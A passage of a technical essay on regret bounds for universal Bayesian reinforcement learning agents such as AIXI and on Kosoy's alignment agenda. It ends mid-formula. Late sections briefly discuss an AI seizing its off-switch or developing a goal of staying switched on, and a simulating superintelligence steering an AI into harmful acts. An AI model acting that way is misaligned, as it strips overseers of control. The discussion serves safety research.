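# Regret bounds for universal Bayesian reinforcement learning agents as a foundation for AI alignment

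## Regret, AIXI and the problem posed in 2018

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by taking actions, receiving an observation and a reward after each one, and using both to choose the next. Regret is the gap between the reward the agent earns and the reward the best possible agent would earn if it fully knew the environment from the start. A regret bound is a theorem that limits this gap. Most known regret bounds apply to fairly narrow problems, such as choosing among slot machines. In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy, who now leads research at the organisation CORAL, published *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda*. Its central proposal is to prove regret bounds for agents that start out knowing almost nothing about their world. Kosoy hopes to use those bounds to define intelligence and to prove that an AI system will pursue the goals its designers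 intend.

### Environments, policies and regret

An environment, written h, is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given everything the agent has seen and done so far. A policy, written π, is a rule that chooses the agent's next action from the same history. A policy and an environment together fix the probability of every possible course of events, and so they fix the expected utility EU_h(π), the total reward that the policy earns in that environment on average. The regret of π in h is

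Reg_h(π) = max over π′ of EU_h(π′) − EU_h(π)

The maximum is over all policies, so regret is never negative. These policies include the one that an expert on h would write. Such an expert knows the probabilities of random events but cannot predict their outcomes, which matters below.

Suppose one slot machine pays out 1 with probability 0.6 and another pays out 1 with probability 0.4. Someone who knows which is better earns 0.6 per pull on average. A newcomer has to try both, and each pull of the worse machine earns 0.2 less on average. If 50 of the newcomer's first 1,000 pulls go to the worse machine, the total expected shortfall, called regret, is 10, or 0.01 per pull. Theorists look for a guarantee that regret per pull goes to zero as play continues. They call this sublinear regret because total regret grows more slowly than the number of pulls.

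The literature measures utility and regret on two scales. The first sums rewards between 0 and 1 over T steps. The second lets the agent run forever and weights the reward n steps ahead by γ^n, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. These weights sum to 1/(1−γ), so multiplying the total by 1−γ brings utility and regret into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity 1/(1−γ) corresponds to T, so the agent plans roughly 100 steps ahead at γ = 0.99 and roughly 1,000 at γ = 0.999. The example in the last row below is a bound proved in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019).

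| | Total regret over T steps | Normalised regret with discount γ |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 0 to T | 0 to 1 |
| Planning horizon | T | 1/(1−γ) |
| Successful learning | grows more slowly than T | goes to 0 as γ approaches 1 |
| Permanent failure | grows in proportion to T | stays above some positive number |
| Kosoy's bound | of order T^(3/4) | of order (1−γ)^(1/4) |

A hypothesis class is the set of environments that the agent treats as possible. It is learnable when there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose normalised regret goes to zero in every member of the class as γ approaches 1. The agent may thus know its planning horizon in advance and adjust its exploration to it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* offers a rule of thumb: a class is learnable if no short run of mistakes is too costly in any of its environments. (Infra-Bayesianism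 is a later theory by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, built on hypotheses that leave part of the world undescribed.)

The definition of learnability does not require regret to shrink at the same rate in every environment. Consider the class of all combination locks, of every length, where the right code brings reward forever and a wrong one only wastes time. An agent can open any particular lock given a long enough horizon. But for any particular horizon, some lock is too long for a learner to crack in time, yet short enough for an agent that knows the code to open at once. The class is therefore learnable, even though its worst-case regret never shrinks.

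### From the average to every environment

A prior, written ζ, gives each hypothesis h a weight ζ(h) before the agent has observed anything, and the weights add up to 1. Worst-case regret is the largest value of Reg_h(π) over the hypothesis class. Bayesian regret is the average under the prior:

BR(π) = Σ ζ(h)·Reg_h(π)

An average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it, so a worst-case bound is also a Bayesian bound, whatever the prior. Going the other way has a price. No term in the sum is negative, so no single term can exceed the whole sum. If the Bayesian regret is at most B, it follows that

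Reg_h(π) ≤ B/ζ(h)

With N equally likely hypotheses, the guarantee for any one environment is N times weaker than the guarantee for the average, as Kosoy notes in the 2019 paper. Under a simplicity prior, which favours environments with short descriptions, a hypothesis that takes K bits to describe has a weight of about 2^−K. The factor is then about 2^K, which is about a million for 20 bits and roughly 10^30 for 100 bits.

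An example in Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) shows that no proof can remove the exponential from a bound that depends on K alone. Only one of N possible actions earns a reward, and it is the same one every time. The agent has to try the actions in some order, and for any order there is an environment in which the rewarded action comes last, so the agent errs N−1 times before finding it. In this example N is about 2^K. By contrast, Hutter's bound for the universal predictor is about 1.4·K errors when its output has no effect on what comes next and a perfectly informed predictor would make no errors. For K = 20, that is 28 errors, against about a million for the agent. The predictor needs fewer because it sees the right answer after every round, while the agent learns from each error only that one more action was wrong.

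As the horizon grows, the regret of a Bayes-optimal policy goes to zero in every environment of a countable learnable class, provided the prior gives each environment positive weight. A Bayes-optimal policy maximises expected utility averaged over the prior. It also minimises Bayesian regret, because the benchmark in the definition of regret does not depend on what the agent does. Since the class is learnable, some family of policies has regret that goes to zero in each environment. Some finite set of hypotheses carries at least 99 per cent of the prior, and the family's average regret over that set goes to zero. Its normalised regret on each of the others is at most 1, so together they add at most 0.01 to the average. The same argument works for any share below 100 per cent, so the family's Bayesian regret goes to zero. The Bayes-optimal policy has Bayesian regret at least as low, so its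 Bayesian regret also goes to zero. Its regret in a single environment h is at most its Bayesian regret divided by the prior weight ζ(h), which stays fixed as γ approaches 1, so this regret goes to zero as well.

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an earlier essay by Kosoy, presents this result as a "frequentist" justification for Bayesian agents, because an agent built to do well on average also does well in each world separately. Hutter had proved an earlier, related result in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002): the Bayes-optimal policy attains the best possible long-run average reward in every environment in a class if any single policy can. The weights must be positive because, as *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) points out, an environment with weight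 zero adds nothing to Bayesian regret, so a Bayes-optimal agent may perform arbitrarily badly in it.

### Two buttons

All of this assumes that the class of environments is learnable, and even a class of two environments may not be. Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons, A or B, at the first step. In world X, pressing A gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and pressing B gives 0 forever. In world Y, the rewards are swapped. The agent cannot observe anything beforehand that tells it which world it is in.

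An agent that presses A with probability p has normalised regret 1−p in X and p in Y. These add up to 1, so the larger is at least 1/2. The Bayesian regret under even odds is ½(1−p) + ½p, which equals 1/2 for every p. A longer horizon T does not lower the normalised regret, because the average total loss grows as T/2.

The two kinds of regret agree here because even odds is the prior least favourable to the agent. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) derives the general result from von Neumann's minimax theorem: for a finite set of bandit problems (the slot-machine setting), the lowest achievable worst-case regret equals the lowest achievable Bayesian regret under the least favourable prior. If the odds are instead nine to one for X, the Bayes-optimal agent presses A and its Bayesian regret is only 0.1, but its regret in Y is 1, the maximum the division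 rule allows (0.1/0.1).

Hutter used an example of this kind, called HeavenHell, in the 2003 article, and Kosoy's 2019 paper contains a close variant. The wrong button is a trap, meaning an irreversible transition that loses the agent a substantial share of all future value. Any class that contains both worlds X and Y is unlearnable, whatever other environments it includes, because the same action is ruinous in one and necessary in the other, and no safe experiment can distinguish them. A trap alone does not make a class unlearnable, because an agent that considers only world X possible presses A.

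The regret changes if there is instead only one environment, in which a fair coin that nobody sees decides which button is the good one. The agent's prospects are the same as under even odds between X and Y, because it still ends up with nothing half the time whatever it does. But its regret drops from 1/2 to 0, since an expert who knows this environment knows only that the coin is fair and can do no better than the agent. Regret therefore depends on whether we count an uncertainty as ignorance about the environment, which the expert doesn't have, or as chance within it, which the expert also faces. Hutter's definition of a probabilistic environment allows both readings, and the expected reward and the Bayes-optimal policy are the same under either. An agent can have zero regret and still lose everything, and a theorem about regret has content only relative to a choice of hypotheses.

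### AIXI

The most ambitious hypothesis class contains every environment that a computer could simulate. Hutter's AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for that class. Its prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s, gives each program that could serve as an environment the weight 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. Each additional bit halves the weight, which makes the prior a mathematical form of Occam's razor.

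At each step AIXI discards all programs that would have produced a different history from the one it has seen. For every policy it could follow from then on, it calculates the future reward under each remaining program and averages the results using the programs' weights. It then takes the first action of the policy with the highest average, observes the result and repeats the process. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI more compactly as the optimal policy for the mixture, which is the environment formed by the weighted sum of all the environments. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration, because it tries something new only when it expects the information to bring at least as much reward as it gives up to get it.

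No computer can run AIXI. Hutter describes a version restricted to programs of length l and running time t, which needs computation of order t·2^l.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) state in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-authored by Hutter, that AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment, but that no agent has a higher average reward under this prior. The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence uses the same average, so AIXI scores highest on it by definition. A regret guarantee for each environment would be much stronger, but the example of the two buttons rules it out, because both worlds are very short programs.

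Hutter noticed this in 2003 and suggested a more lenient measure, which counts the decisions on which AIXI differs from a fully informed agent in the same situation. Pressing the wrong button then counts as one error, however much future reward it loses. Hutter considered this fairer to an agent that had no way of knowing which button was wrong. The measure is reasonable for learning but nearly useless for safety, because an agent that ruins everything at the first step can make no further errors.

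### The 2018 agenda

Kosoy uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to make choices that effectively promote one's goals in an environment that is not fully known. A regret bound states precisely how effective those choices are. If the reward in the theorem is what people actually want, then a limit on lost reward is also, to some extent, a guarantee of aligned behaviour. This would be trivial if the agent were given the correct reward function, but Kosoy has in mind agents that must learn from humans what the reward is, or which actions are safe, so a regret bound also covers the learning of values. The agenda's other branches (value learning, hostile sub-agents that might arise inside an AI's own reasoning, and self-improvement) all depend on the part that Kosoy calls universal reinforcement learning.

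That part begins with four objections to AIXI. As the two-button example showed, traps make the class of all computable environments unlearnable, so no agent has sublinear regret over it.

AIXI is also modeled as separate from its environment, which can affect it only through observations and rewards. A real robot, however, has a computer that someone could break into and reprogram. Kosoy links this to traps, since one can model the destruction or alteration of the agent as a move into a state it cannot leave. The agent cannot learn about this danger from experience, because the first occurrence would already have destroyed or altered it.

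The complaint Kosoy prioritizes, called irreflexivity, concerns how complex an agent's hypotheses can be. AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains a second AIXI. Restricting the agent to feasible computation does not solve the problem, because an agent can only work with hypotheses simpler than itself, and the universe, which contains the agent, is more complex than the agent. Kosoy proposes using hypotheses that describe the world only partially. Genewein and colleagues also list AIXI's absence from its own hypothesis class as a shortcoming, and point to recent work in which the agent reasons about environments that contain other universal agents.

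The last complaint concerns puzzles such as Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take a closed box alone or together with a second box that holds a small sum. A reliable predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it foresaw that the player would take that box alone. AIXI appears to reason that its choice cannot change what is already in the closed box, so it takes both and ends up poorer. Kosoy treats this as the least clear-cut of the four complaints. If the game repeats, AIXI will notice that the large sum appears whenever it takes only the closed box, and will learn to take only that box. Kosoy's working hypothesis in 2018 was that solving the other problems would mostly resolve the paradoxes.

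What Kosoy wants in AIXI's place is a performance guarantee, preferably a regret bound, that is strong enough and general enough to serve as a definition of general intelligence. The specific algorithm is secondary and serves mainly to prove that the guarantee is attainable. Much depends on finding the right prior, and Kosoy sets three conditions for it:

1. It allows a sufficiently good sublinear regret bound, which a computationally feasible algorithm can attain.
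2. It ranks hypotheses by the complexity of their description, in some suitable sense.
3. It keeps a weaker form of the universality of Solomonoff's prior.

These conditions conflict, because removing hypotheses makes a regret bound easier to prove but makes the prior less universal. A simplicity prior does not exclude the dangerous cases, since worlds X and Y are among the simplest environments and both receive a large weight. A regret bound therefore also needs either an assumption that excludes such pairs, such as that the world is forgiving, or a source of the missing knowledge, such as a human advisor.

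Kosoy also wants bounds that rely less on trial and error. Known regret bounds typically require the agent to go through many full cycles of the environment's response before it performs well, while an agent with a good model should be able to extrapolate from part of a cycle. The agenda suggests exploiting layered structure, in which slow processes are built on fast ones and large structures on small ones. An agent might learn the general type of its environment before the details, much as physicists worked out the behaviour of everyday matter without knowing what happens at the smallest scales.

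Kosoy proposes to work in three stages. The first is to determine how much an agent could learn from its observations with unlimited computing power. The second is what Kosoy calls weak feasibility, where computing time may grow polynomially with the number of hypotheses, or equivalently exponentially with the length of the true one. Posterior sampling over a short list of hypotheses meets this standard. The agent draws one hypothesis from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for it for a while, and then draws again. The third stage is strong feasibility, which requires polynomial time for the full hypothesis space. In 2018 Kosoy knew of theoretical guarantees at that level only in narrow cases, such as environments with a small number of states. Training a neural network exactly is intractable in the worst case, yet engineers routinely train large networks, and for strong feasibility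 Kosoy is willing to accept algorithms that depend on a similar gap between the worst case and the cases that arise in practice.

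## Three views on whether regret bounds are the right foundation

Nobody in this debate denies that regret bounds are worth proving, but people disagree about whether the bounds should define intelligence and be the basis for proving alignment. Kosoy wants a guarantee that holds in each possible world separately. Others think good average performance under a well-chosen prior is enough. A third group doubts that either kind of theorem will describe the systems people build.

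### A guarantee for each world

Kosoy wants what statisticians call a frequentist guarantee, which means that, within stated assumptions, the learner approaches the best possible performance whatever the true source of its data. Bayes-optimality alone ensures only good performance on average across possible sources. Kosoy's status report, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), gives three reasons for wanting more than Bayes-optimality.

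Under Kosoy's definition of learning, an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. Learning which hypothesis is true then means converging on the best behaviour for that hypothesis, and regret measures how far the agent falls short of it. The speed of convergence also matters, because designers who expect an AI to learn human values from people need to know whether it can do so in a practical amount of time.

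Another reason is that we live in only one universe, and an agent that does very well on average across many possible worlds can still do badly in this one. Kosoy makes the same point about danger, arguing that since people fear a misaligned superintelligence would kill them in this universe, a theory of intelligence ought to explain why such a system would be effective here.

The last reason comes from human history. Evolution selected people for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet their descendants write code and design rockets. Kosoy takes this as a hint that intelligence has some guarantee that holds well beyond the environment that produced it.

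If the agent has the right reward, whether given or learned, the same guarantee covers alignment. Kosoy compares it to a security proof in cryptography, which depends on its assumptions and doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. The proof reduces the problem to checking whether its assumptions hold in the actual machine. Kosoy thinks this is much better than relying on a chain of informal arguments, any of which could contain a mistake.

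Kosoy expects the same bounds to deal with hostile hypotheses, a danger that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano identified. Suppose a superintelligence somewhere else, which Kosoy calls Mu, simulates a world that matches everything an AI on Earth has seen so far. The AI cannot tell whether it is on Earth or in the simulation, and a simplicity prior might even favour the simulation. Mu plans to make the simulation diverge from the real world at some pivotal moment, in a way that leads an AI expecting the change to do something harmful beforehand. That act would cause large regret on Earth, so a strong enough bound for Earth rules it out. Kosoy would achieve this by letting the AI hand control to a human advisor. The AI does so when the two hypotheses call for different actions, sees the advisor behave as someone on Earth would, and discards the hypothesis that it is in Mu's simulation.

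This defence of regret bounds still depends on choosing a good prior. If the prior gives Earth very little weight, dividing the Bayesian regret bound by that weight may give a guarantee for Earth that rules nothing out. Kosoy accepts that Mu could win if its hypothesis were overwhelmingly more likely than Earth. A possible remedy is to count the AI's own source code as a single unit of complexity, which would make Earth simpler to describe.

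### A good prior

Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher who debated the agenda with Kosoy in 2018, would keep the prior but drop the regret guarantee. Taylor thinks that long-run optimality in every environment suits bounded tasks, where an agent can try things and recover, but not choices that a civilisation makes only once. For example, nobody can test a theory of nuclear deterrence by starting wars. Dealing with the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer took scientific and political knowledge that no one could have found alone in a lifetime. Taylor thinks people avoid such traps by reasoning as well as by learning from experience.

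The disagreement is clearest in the two-button example. Kosoy asked what assumption about the world could rule out one of the two cases. Taylor answered that neither should be ruled out, and that the agent should hold a fixed prior, as AIXI does, and maximise expected utility.

Kosoy objected that learning algorithms with regret bounds do not have to try everything. For example, an agent using posterior sampling never tries an action that its beliefs rule out. Taylor replied that an agent's beliefs might not rule out a disastrous action. An agent might give 5 per cent credence to the idea that nuclear war would be good, perhaps because it would eliminate other destructive technologies. Under posterior sampling, this agent would start a war with probability 5 per cent at every draw. If its credence did not change, the chance that it had started one would pass one half at the fourteenth draw.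 A Bayes-optimal agent would instead weigh the 5 per cent chance that war is good against the 95 per cent chance that it is not.

Kosoy answered that the agent would presumably drop the pro-war hypothesis first, because if that hypothesis were true, the agent's peaceful policy should be losing value quickly. This works only if the evidence against the hypothesis arrives during peace, before an unlucky draw leads to war. Kosoy suggested a way to formalise the idea but had no proof.

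Taylor also has a different explanation for human success. Evolution selects among many priors, many of them simple, so it is no coincidence that the survivors have one that suits this world. They don't need to do well in all other worlds. Kosoy replied that this doesn't explain the fact that some simple prior does so well here. Taylor agreed that the fact needs explaining and that Bayesian theory cannot prove it, at least for agents with limited computing power.

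Kosoy's main argument against relying on the prior is that it can lead to "Bayesian paranoia". An agent with a simplicity prior might find it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to hell. It would then never lift the arm, and so never learn that doing so is harmless. Kosoy suspects that rationality includes a degree of optimism, and points to early experimenters with electricity and chemical reactions, who arguably knew too little physics to be sure that they would not destroy the world. Their survival is weaker evidence for optimism than it looks, because nobody would be left to record an experiment that had destroyed the world.

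Taylor's proposal also faces a computational objection. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, once traps are possible, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard (no known algorithm does it efficiently in general), including when there are only a few deterministic hypotheses. The proposal therefore specifies what an agent should aim for but not how to compute it. Kosoy considered a compromise in which intelligence means approaching Bayes-optimality. Regret bounds would still serve to guarantee that human knowledge and values reach the machine.

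### What AIXI's optimality amounts to

AIXI is a natural test of Taylor's view, since it is Bayes-optimal by definition. Hutter proved in 2002 that it is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments, so this result does not set AIXI apart. Suppose a rival policy beats the original in some environment. At some point, the original must be more likely than the rival to take some action. Another environment leads up to that point and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes that action, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse there, so it does not dominate the original.

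A more damaging result, which Leike first published with Hutter, is the dogmatic prior. Start from a universal prior like AIXI's and pick any computable deterministic policy π, however poor. Then change the prior so that the agent obeys π:

1. Give every environment a twin. The twin behaves exactly like the original as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, the twin pays 0 from then on.
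2. Give the twins 99 per cent of the total prior weight and leave the originals with 1 per cent.
3. Let the agent follow π for a while. Each twin has predicted the same observations as its original, so the evidence cannot shift weight from the twins to the originals. The twins still hold 99 per cent.
4. Compare the agent's options, with values scaled from 0 to 1. If it continues to follow π, it expects whatever π earns. If it departs from π, it can expect at most 1 from the originals and 0 from the twins, which averages to at most 0.01.

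The agent's behavior is a precise form of the paranoia Kosoy describes. It follows π as long as it expects π to earn more than 0.01. If π earns 0.05 and some other action would earn 1 forever, the agent never learns this and never takes that action.

The altered prior is still universal, because every computable environment keeps at least 1 per cent of its former weight, which is equivalent to making its program about seven bits longer. Such a change hardly matters for pure prediction, because choosing a different universal programming language adds at most a fixed number of errors. AIXI has no comparable guarantee. Leike gives the example of an agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If π gets every third bit right, a dogmatic AIXI will too, and it will do worse than tossing a coin. The threat fails only if the agent considers nothing beyond the next reward.

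The same construction undermines the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum under the original prior. Leike concludes that AIXI is a "relative" theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of prior.

A defender of Taylor's view can answer that the claim was always about a good prior, and that nobody proposes to use a dogmatic one. That is fair, and Leike's theorem does not show that any ordinary prior is dogmatic. It does show that a prior needs more to be good than giving some weight to the truth and being within a few bits of a sensible prior. Taylor hopes learning theory will help find the right prior, and doubts that anyone can simply write it down.

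Hutter once wrote, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal." The current claim is narrower. Genewein and colleagues call universal AI "theoretically well understood", but they claim only that AIXI performs best on average under its own prior.

### Optimality in the limit of time

Researchers have also tried to define optimality without a prior or regret. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) compares, at each moment, V*, the most that any policy could still earn from the agent's present situation, with V^π, what the agent's own policy will earn from there. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap V* − V^π goes to zero over time in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over time goes to zero, so it may keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

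Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from its current position. If it has pressed the wrong one of the two buttons, it will earn nothing, but no other policy could earn anything from there either. The gap is therefore zero from the second step on, and the agent counts as optimal although its regret is as large as it can be. Lattimore and Hutter point this out and think it unavoidable in environments where mistakes can't be undone. Kosoy's definition of learnability instead takes the limit as the planning horizon grows and counts all rewards from the first step, so the loss from an early disaster is always included.

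An agent can also waste any finite number of steps and still be asymptotically optimal. In one respect, though, asymptotic optimality is stricter than a regret bound. An agent that pulls the worse of two slot machines at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has very low regret, but it falls short of the optimal value again at each of those steps, so the gap does not converge to zero. Leike proves that asymptotic optimality implies sublinear regret if the agent can recover from its mistakes and the discounting meets some conditions.

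Aiming for asymptotic optimality is dangerous in environments where the agent cannot recover from mistakes. The agent has to keep exploring forever, for periods as long as its planning horizon, because the environment may have changed since it last explored. It even has to explore traps, in case one of them contains a high reward. Leike credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the resulting dilemma that the agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal.

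Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal over all computable environments. In one environment, a safe action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step, and another action leads through a long stretch of zero rewards and back to the start. After enough unrewarded attempts, AIXI concludes that the detour is not worth another try. A second environment behaves identically up to that point, but afterwards there is a permanent reward of 1 at the end of the detour. AIXI never tries the detour again, so it loses 1/2 per step forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

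Hutter's self-optimising theorem is consistent with this. Leike explains that it describes how a Bayes-optimal agent would act on a history with enough exploration, which the agent's own history may lack. The theorem does apply to AIXI-like agents whose hypotheses are all finite Markov decision processes in which no mistake is permanent, if the planning horizon keeps growing. Exploration then takes up a vanishing share of the horizon.

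Other agents also face limits. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic agent is strongly asymptotically optimal over all computable deterministic environments. A computable deterministic agent cannot be even weakly asymptotically optimal over this class, because an environment can compute the agent's next action and reward only the alternatives.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* avoids the first of these results by adding randomness. Its agent, AIQI, predicts its own future rewards for each available action instead of modeling the environment. It picks the action with the highest prediction, except that it occasionally acts at random. For any tolerance ε, one can set AIQI up so that, with probability 1, the gap eventually settles at ε or below. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the theorem allows at most one random action in 10,000 steps on average.

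The theorem makes a "grain of truth" assumption, which means that AIQI's possible predictors must include the correct one for the rewards its own behaviour produces. This is circular, because the behaviour depends on the predictors. The known solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The theorem also puts no limit on how long learning takes. AIQI never stops taking random actions, so if a fatal action is always available, it will eventually take it, after which it again counts as optimal.

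### Do the theorems reach real systems?

Kosoy's programme assumes that intelligence has a mathematical theory. Kosoy also suspects, with less confidence, that intelligence has a simple algorithm at its core. The argument again rests on human versatility. If intelligence were a collection of unrelated tricks, trial and error on prehistoric problems would have produced competence at almost nothing except those problems, and the Moon landing would be very surprising. Trial and error could plausibly have found a simple general algorithm, however.

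Sceptics have a third option, which is that intelligence consists of many innovations, each of which helps a little with a fairly wide range of tasks. The human body is similar, in that people can handle all sorts of objects though no single principle explains how. Kosoy replied that the body does have a simple core (a spine, jointed arms and legs, fingers), and that only a few innovations will matter to a theory that ignores polynomial factors in computing time. Even if he is right, such a theory treats a system that needs a day for a task as equal to one that needs a century.

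Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, questions whether powerful systems will resemble Bayesian agents, because a deep reinforcement learning system does not keep a list of hypotheses and update their probabilities. Kosoy replies that it doesn't need to, because any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit for some natural prior. This includes deep reinforcement learning, although nobody yet knows how to describe the prior or how fast the regret shrinks. Kosoy sees early clues in theorems about what small neural networks can learn.

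This reply depends on the word "natural", because every computable deterministic policy has low Bayesian regret under some prior, as the dogmatic construction shows. A policy π is optimal in each twin environment, since any departure from it earns no reward. If the prior puts 99 per cent of its weight on the twins, the Bayesian regret of π is at most 0.01, even if π does nothing. Until someone describes the prior for deep learning, the claim does not distinguish a trained network from one that does nothing.

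Byrnes encourages Kosoy to carry on but has a further, low-confidence worry that a regret bound seems to solve hard safety problems too easily. For example, the bound implies that the AI won't seize control of its off-switch, because doing so would score badly and the bound excludes bad scores. Byrnes doesn't dispute this logic, but he doubts that anyone can prove the bound for a capable system without first solving the safety problem it appears to remove. If a class of algorithms tends to develop its own goals, a general bound for that class is false, and a proof can cover only the algorithms with a specific remedy built in.

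Updating probabilities on a fixed list of hypotheses cannot give a system goals of its own, but Byrnes thinks a system that does only this will never invent concepts as people do. To predict how an author will judge a new idea for an essay, an AI has to think of the idea and work out where it leads. Byrnes believes this requires a search in which the system pursues thoughts it finds rewarding, and that such a search can develop its own goals, including keeping itself switched on. The danger would then arise while the system is building its prior, before any theorem about using the prior applies.

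Kosoy's method is to solve a simplified problem that keeps some of the real difficulty, and then remove the simplifications one at a time. This answers the objection that the current models are unrealistic, but it does not show that the simplified problem contains the difficulty Byrnes has in mind.

### Irreversible mistakes and worlds outside the hypothesis class

A major source of disagreement is what anyone can guarantee when mistakes are irreversible. Kosoy looks for a forgiving world or an advisor, while Taylor would rely on a good prior without a guarantee. The dogmatic prior shows that Taylor's approach can also fail by making the agent too cautious to act.

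The other question is what anyone can guarantee when the true world is not among the agent's hypotheses. Kosoy's argument that we live in only one universe applies strongly here, because that universe is too complex to be among the worlds a realistic agent averages over. An evolved prior of the kind Taylor describes does not contain it either. Reflective oracles help with worlds that contain other agents, but *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that all the agents must use the same oracle, as if someone had designed them together. Kosoy regards traps as a flaw in the usual definition of a guarantee, but a world outside the hypothesis class may require a different kind of agent.

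## Guarantees when the true environment is among the hypotheses

Even if the true environment is among an agent's hypotheses, traps rule out a regret bound over all computable environments. Researchers have avoided this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes, or by giving it someone it can ask for help.

### When the agent can recover

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves a result of the first kind for posterior sampling in any countable class of environments, including the class of all computable ones. The agent draws a new environment from its posterior once per effective horizon. The effective horizon H_t(ε) is the number of steps after time t needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the remaining discount weight. The agent reduces ε towards zero over time.

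In every environment in the class, the expected gap between the best possible value and the agent's value approaches zero over time. The agent may keep making serious mistakes, but with a probability that approaches zero. Leike and colleagues need one condition on the true environment and three on the discounting to turn this result into a regret bound.

Let V*_t be the most that any policy can still earn from time t on, as a share of the remaining discount weight. The environment is recoverable if

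max over π of |E[V*_t after following the best policy] − E[V*_t after following π]| → 0 as t → ∞

An agent could thus behave as badly as possible until time t, switch to the best policy, and lose only a vanishing share of what was left to earn. The conditions on the discounting are:

- Every time step has a positive weight.
- The weights decrease over time.
- For every ε, the effective horizon H_t(ε) grows more slowly than t.

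Total undiscounted regret then grows more slowly than the number of steps. Only the true environment has to be recoverable. Other environments in the class can contain traps, but the theorem gives no regret guarantee if the true environment has one. This result is close to the universal bound called for in the 2018 agenda, except that it has no rate. Leike and colleagues think a rate is probably impossible for so broad a class.

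Geometric discounting, where the weights are γ^t, meets all three of the theorem's conditions, so Kosoy's objection that the theorem excludes it is not strictly correct. But its effective horizon stays the same as the agent ages. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it is always 459 steps. A mistake that leads to ten steps without reward therefore loses almost 10 per cent of the remaining value whenever it happens, and the environment is not recoverable. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that geometric discounting makes their assumption very strong. They offer the alternative weights e^(−√t)/√t, whose horizon grows in proportion to √t, so losing ten steps matters less as the agent ages. Kosoy's definition of learnability instead lets γ approach 1, so the share of value lost in ten steps, 1 − γ^10, goes to zero.

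Posterior sampling can also explore far more than is worthwhile. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.99, one of 1,000 others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Over 1,000 steps, a Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first machine and loses 10. Posterior sampling, even if it draws a new hypothesis after every pull, tries about 500 machines before it finds the best one and loses about 500. If the class contains its own mixture, designers can limit this loss by giving the mixture nearly all of the prior weight, so that the agent acts like AIXI most of the time. Its Legg–Hutter score will then be close to AIXI's and the theorem will still hold, though learning will presumably be slower.

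### Asking an advisor

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning allows both traps and geometric discounting. The agent has N equally likely hypotheses, each a Markov decision process with the same finite set of states, and it knows the reward of every state. At each step it can act or delegate to an advisor. If it delegates, it sees which action the advisor chooses and the result. Each hypothesis therefore also describes how the advisor behaves.

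Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane if two things hold in every state: the advisor never enters a trap, and takes an optimal action with probability above ε. This is a low standard of competence. With two slot machines, someone who picks at random is ε-sane for any ε below 1/2. An agent that delegated every decision to this person would keep losing reward forever, so it has to learn from the advisor which actions are safe and work out for itself which are best. It proceeds as follows:

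1. At the start of each interval of T steps, draw a hypothesis from current beliefs and adopt an optimal policy for it.
2. Before each action, check every hypothesis still on the list. If the advisor might take this action under all of them, take it. If the advisor would never take it under even one of them, delegate.
3. Update the beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the new state and the advisor's action if there was one.
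4. Discard every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If this removes the hypothesis drawn in step 1, take only actions that pass the check until the interval ends, and delegate when there are none.

An action that a sane advisor might take is never a trap. An action that passes the check is therefore safe as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, and the chance that the agent has discarded it is at most about ηN. The agent discards very unlikely hypotheses despite this risk because keeping even one could make it delegate indefinitely.

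Delegations are rare because each one is informative. When the agent delegates in step 2, hypotheses with a combined probability of at least η imply that the advisor takes the action in question more than a fraction ε of the time, while others with a combined probability of at least η imply that the advisor never takes it. Watching the advisor therefore yields information of order ηε on average. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so it delegates at most about ln N/(ηε) times on average.

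A higher η means fewer delegations but a greater risk of discarding the truth. The best compromise is an η of order (1−γ)^(1/4) and intervals of order (1−γ)^(−1/4) steps. Normalised regret is then of order (1−γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations is of order (1−γ)^(−1/4). For a horizon of 10^8 steps these expressions equal 0.01 and 100, but the factors in front of them are large. In full, the regret bound for each hypothesis is

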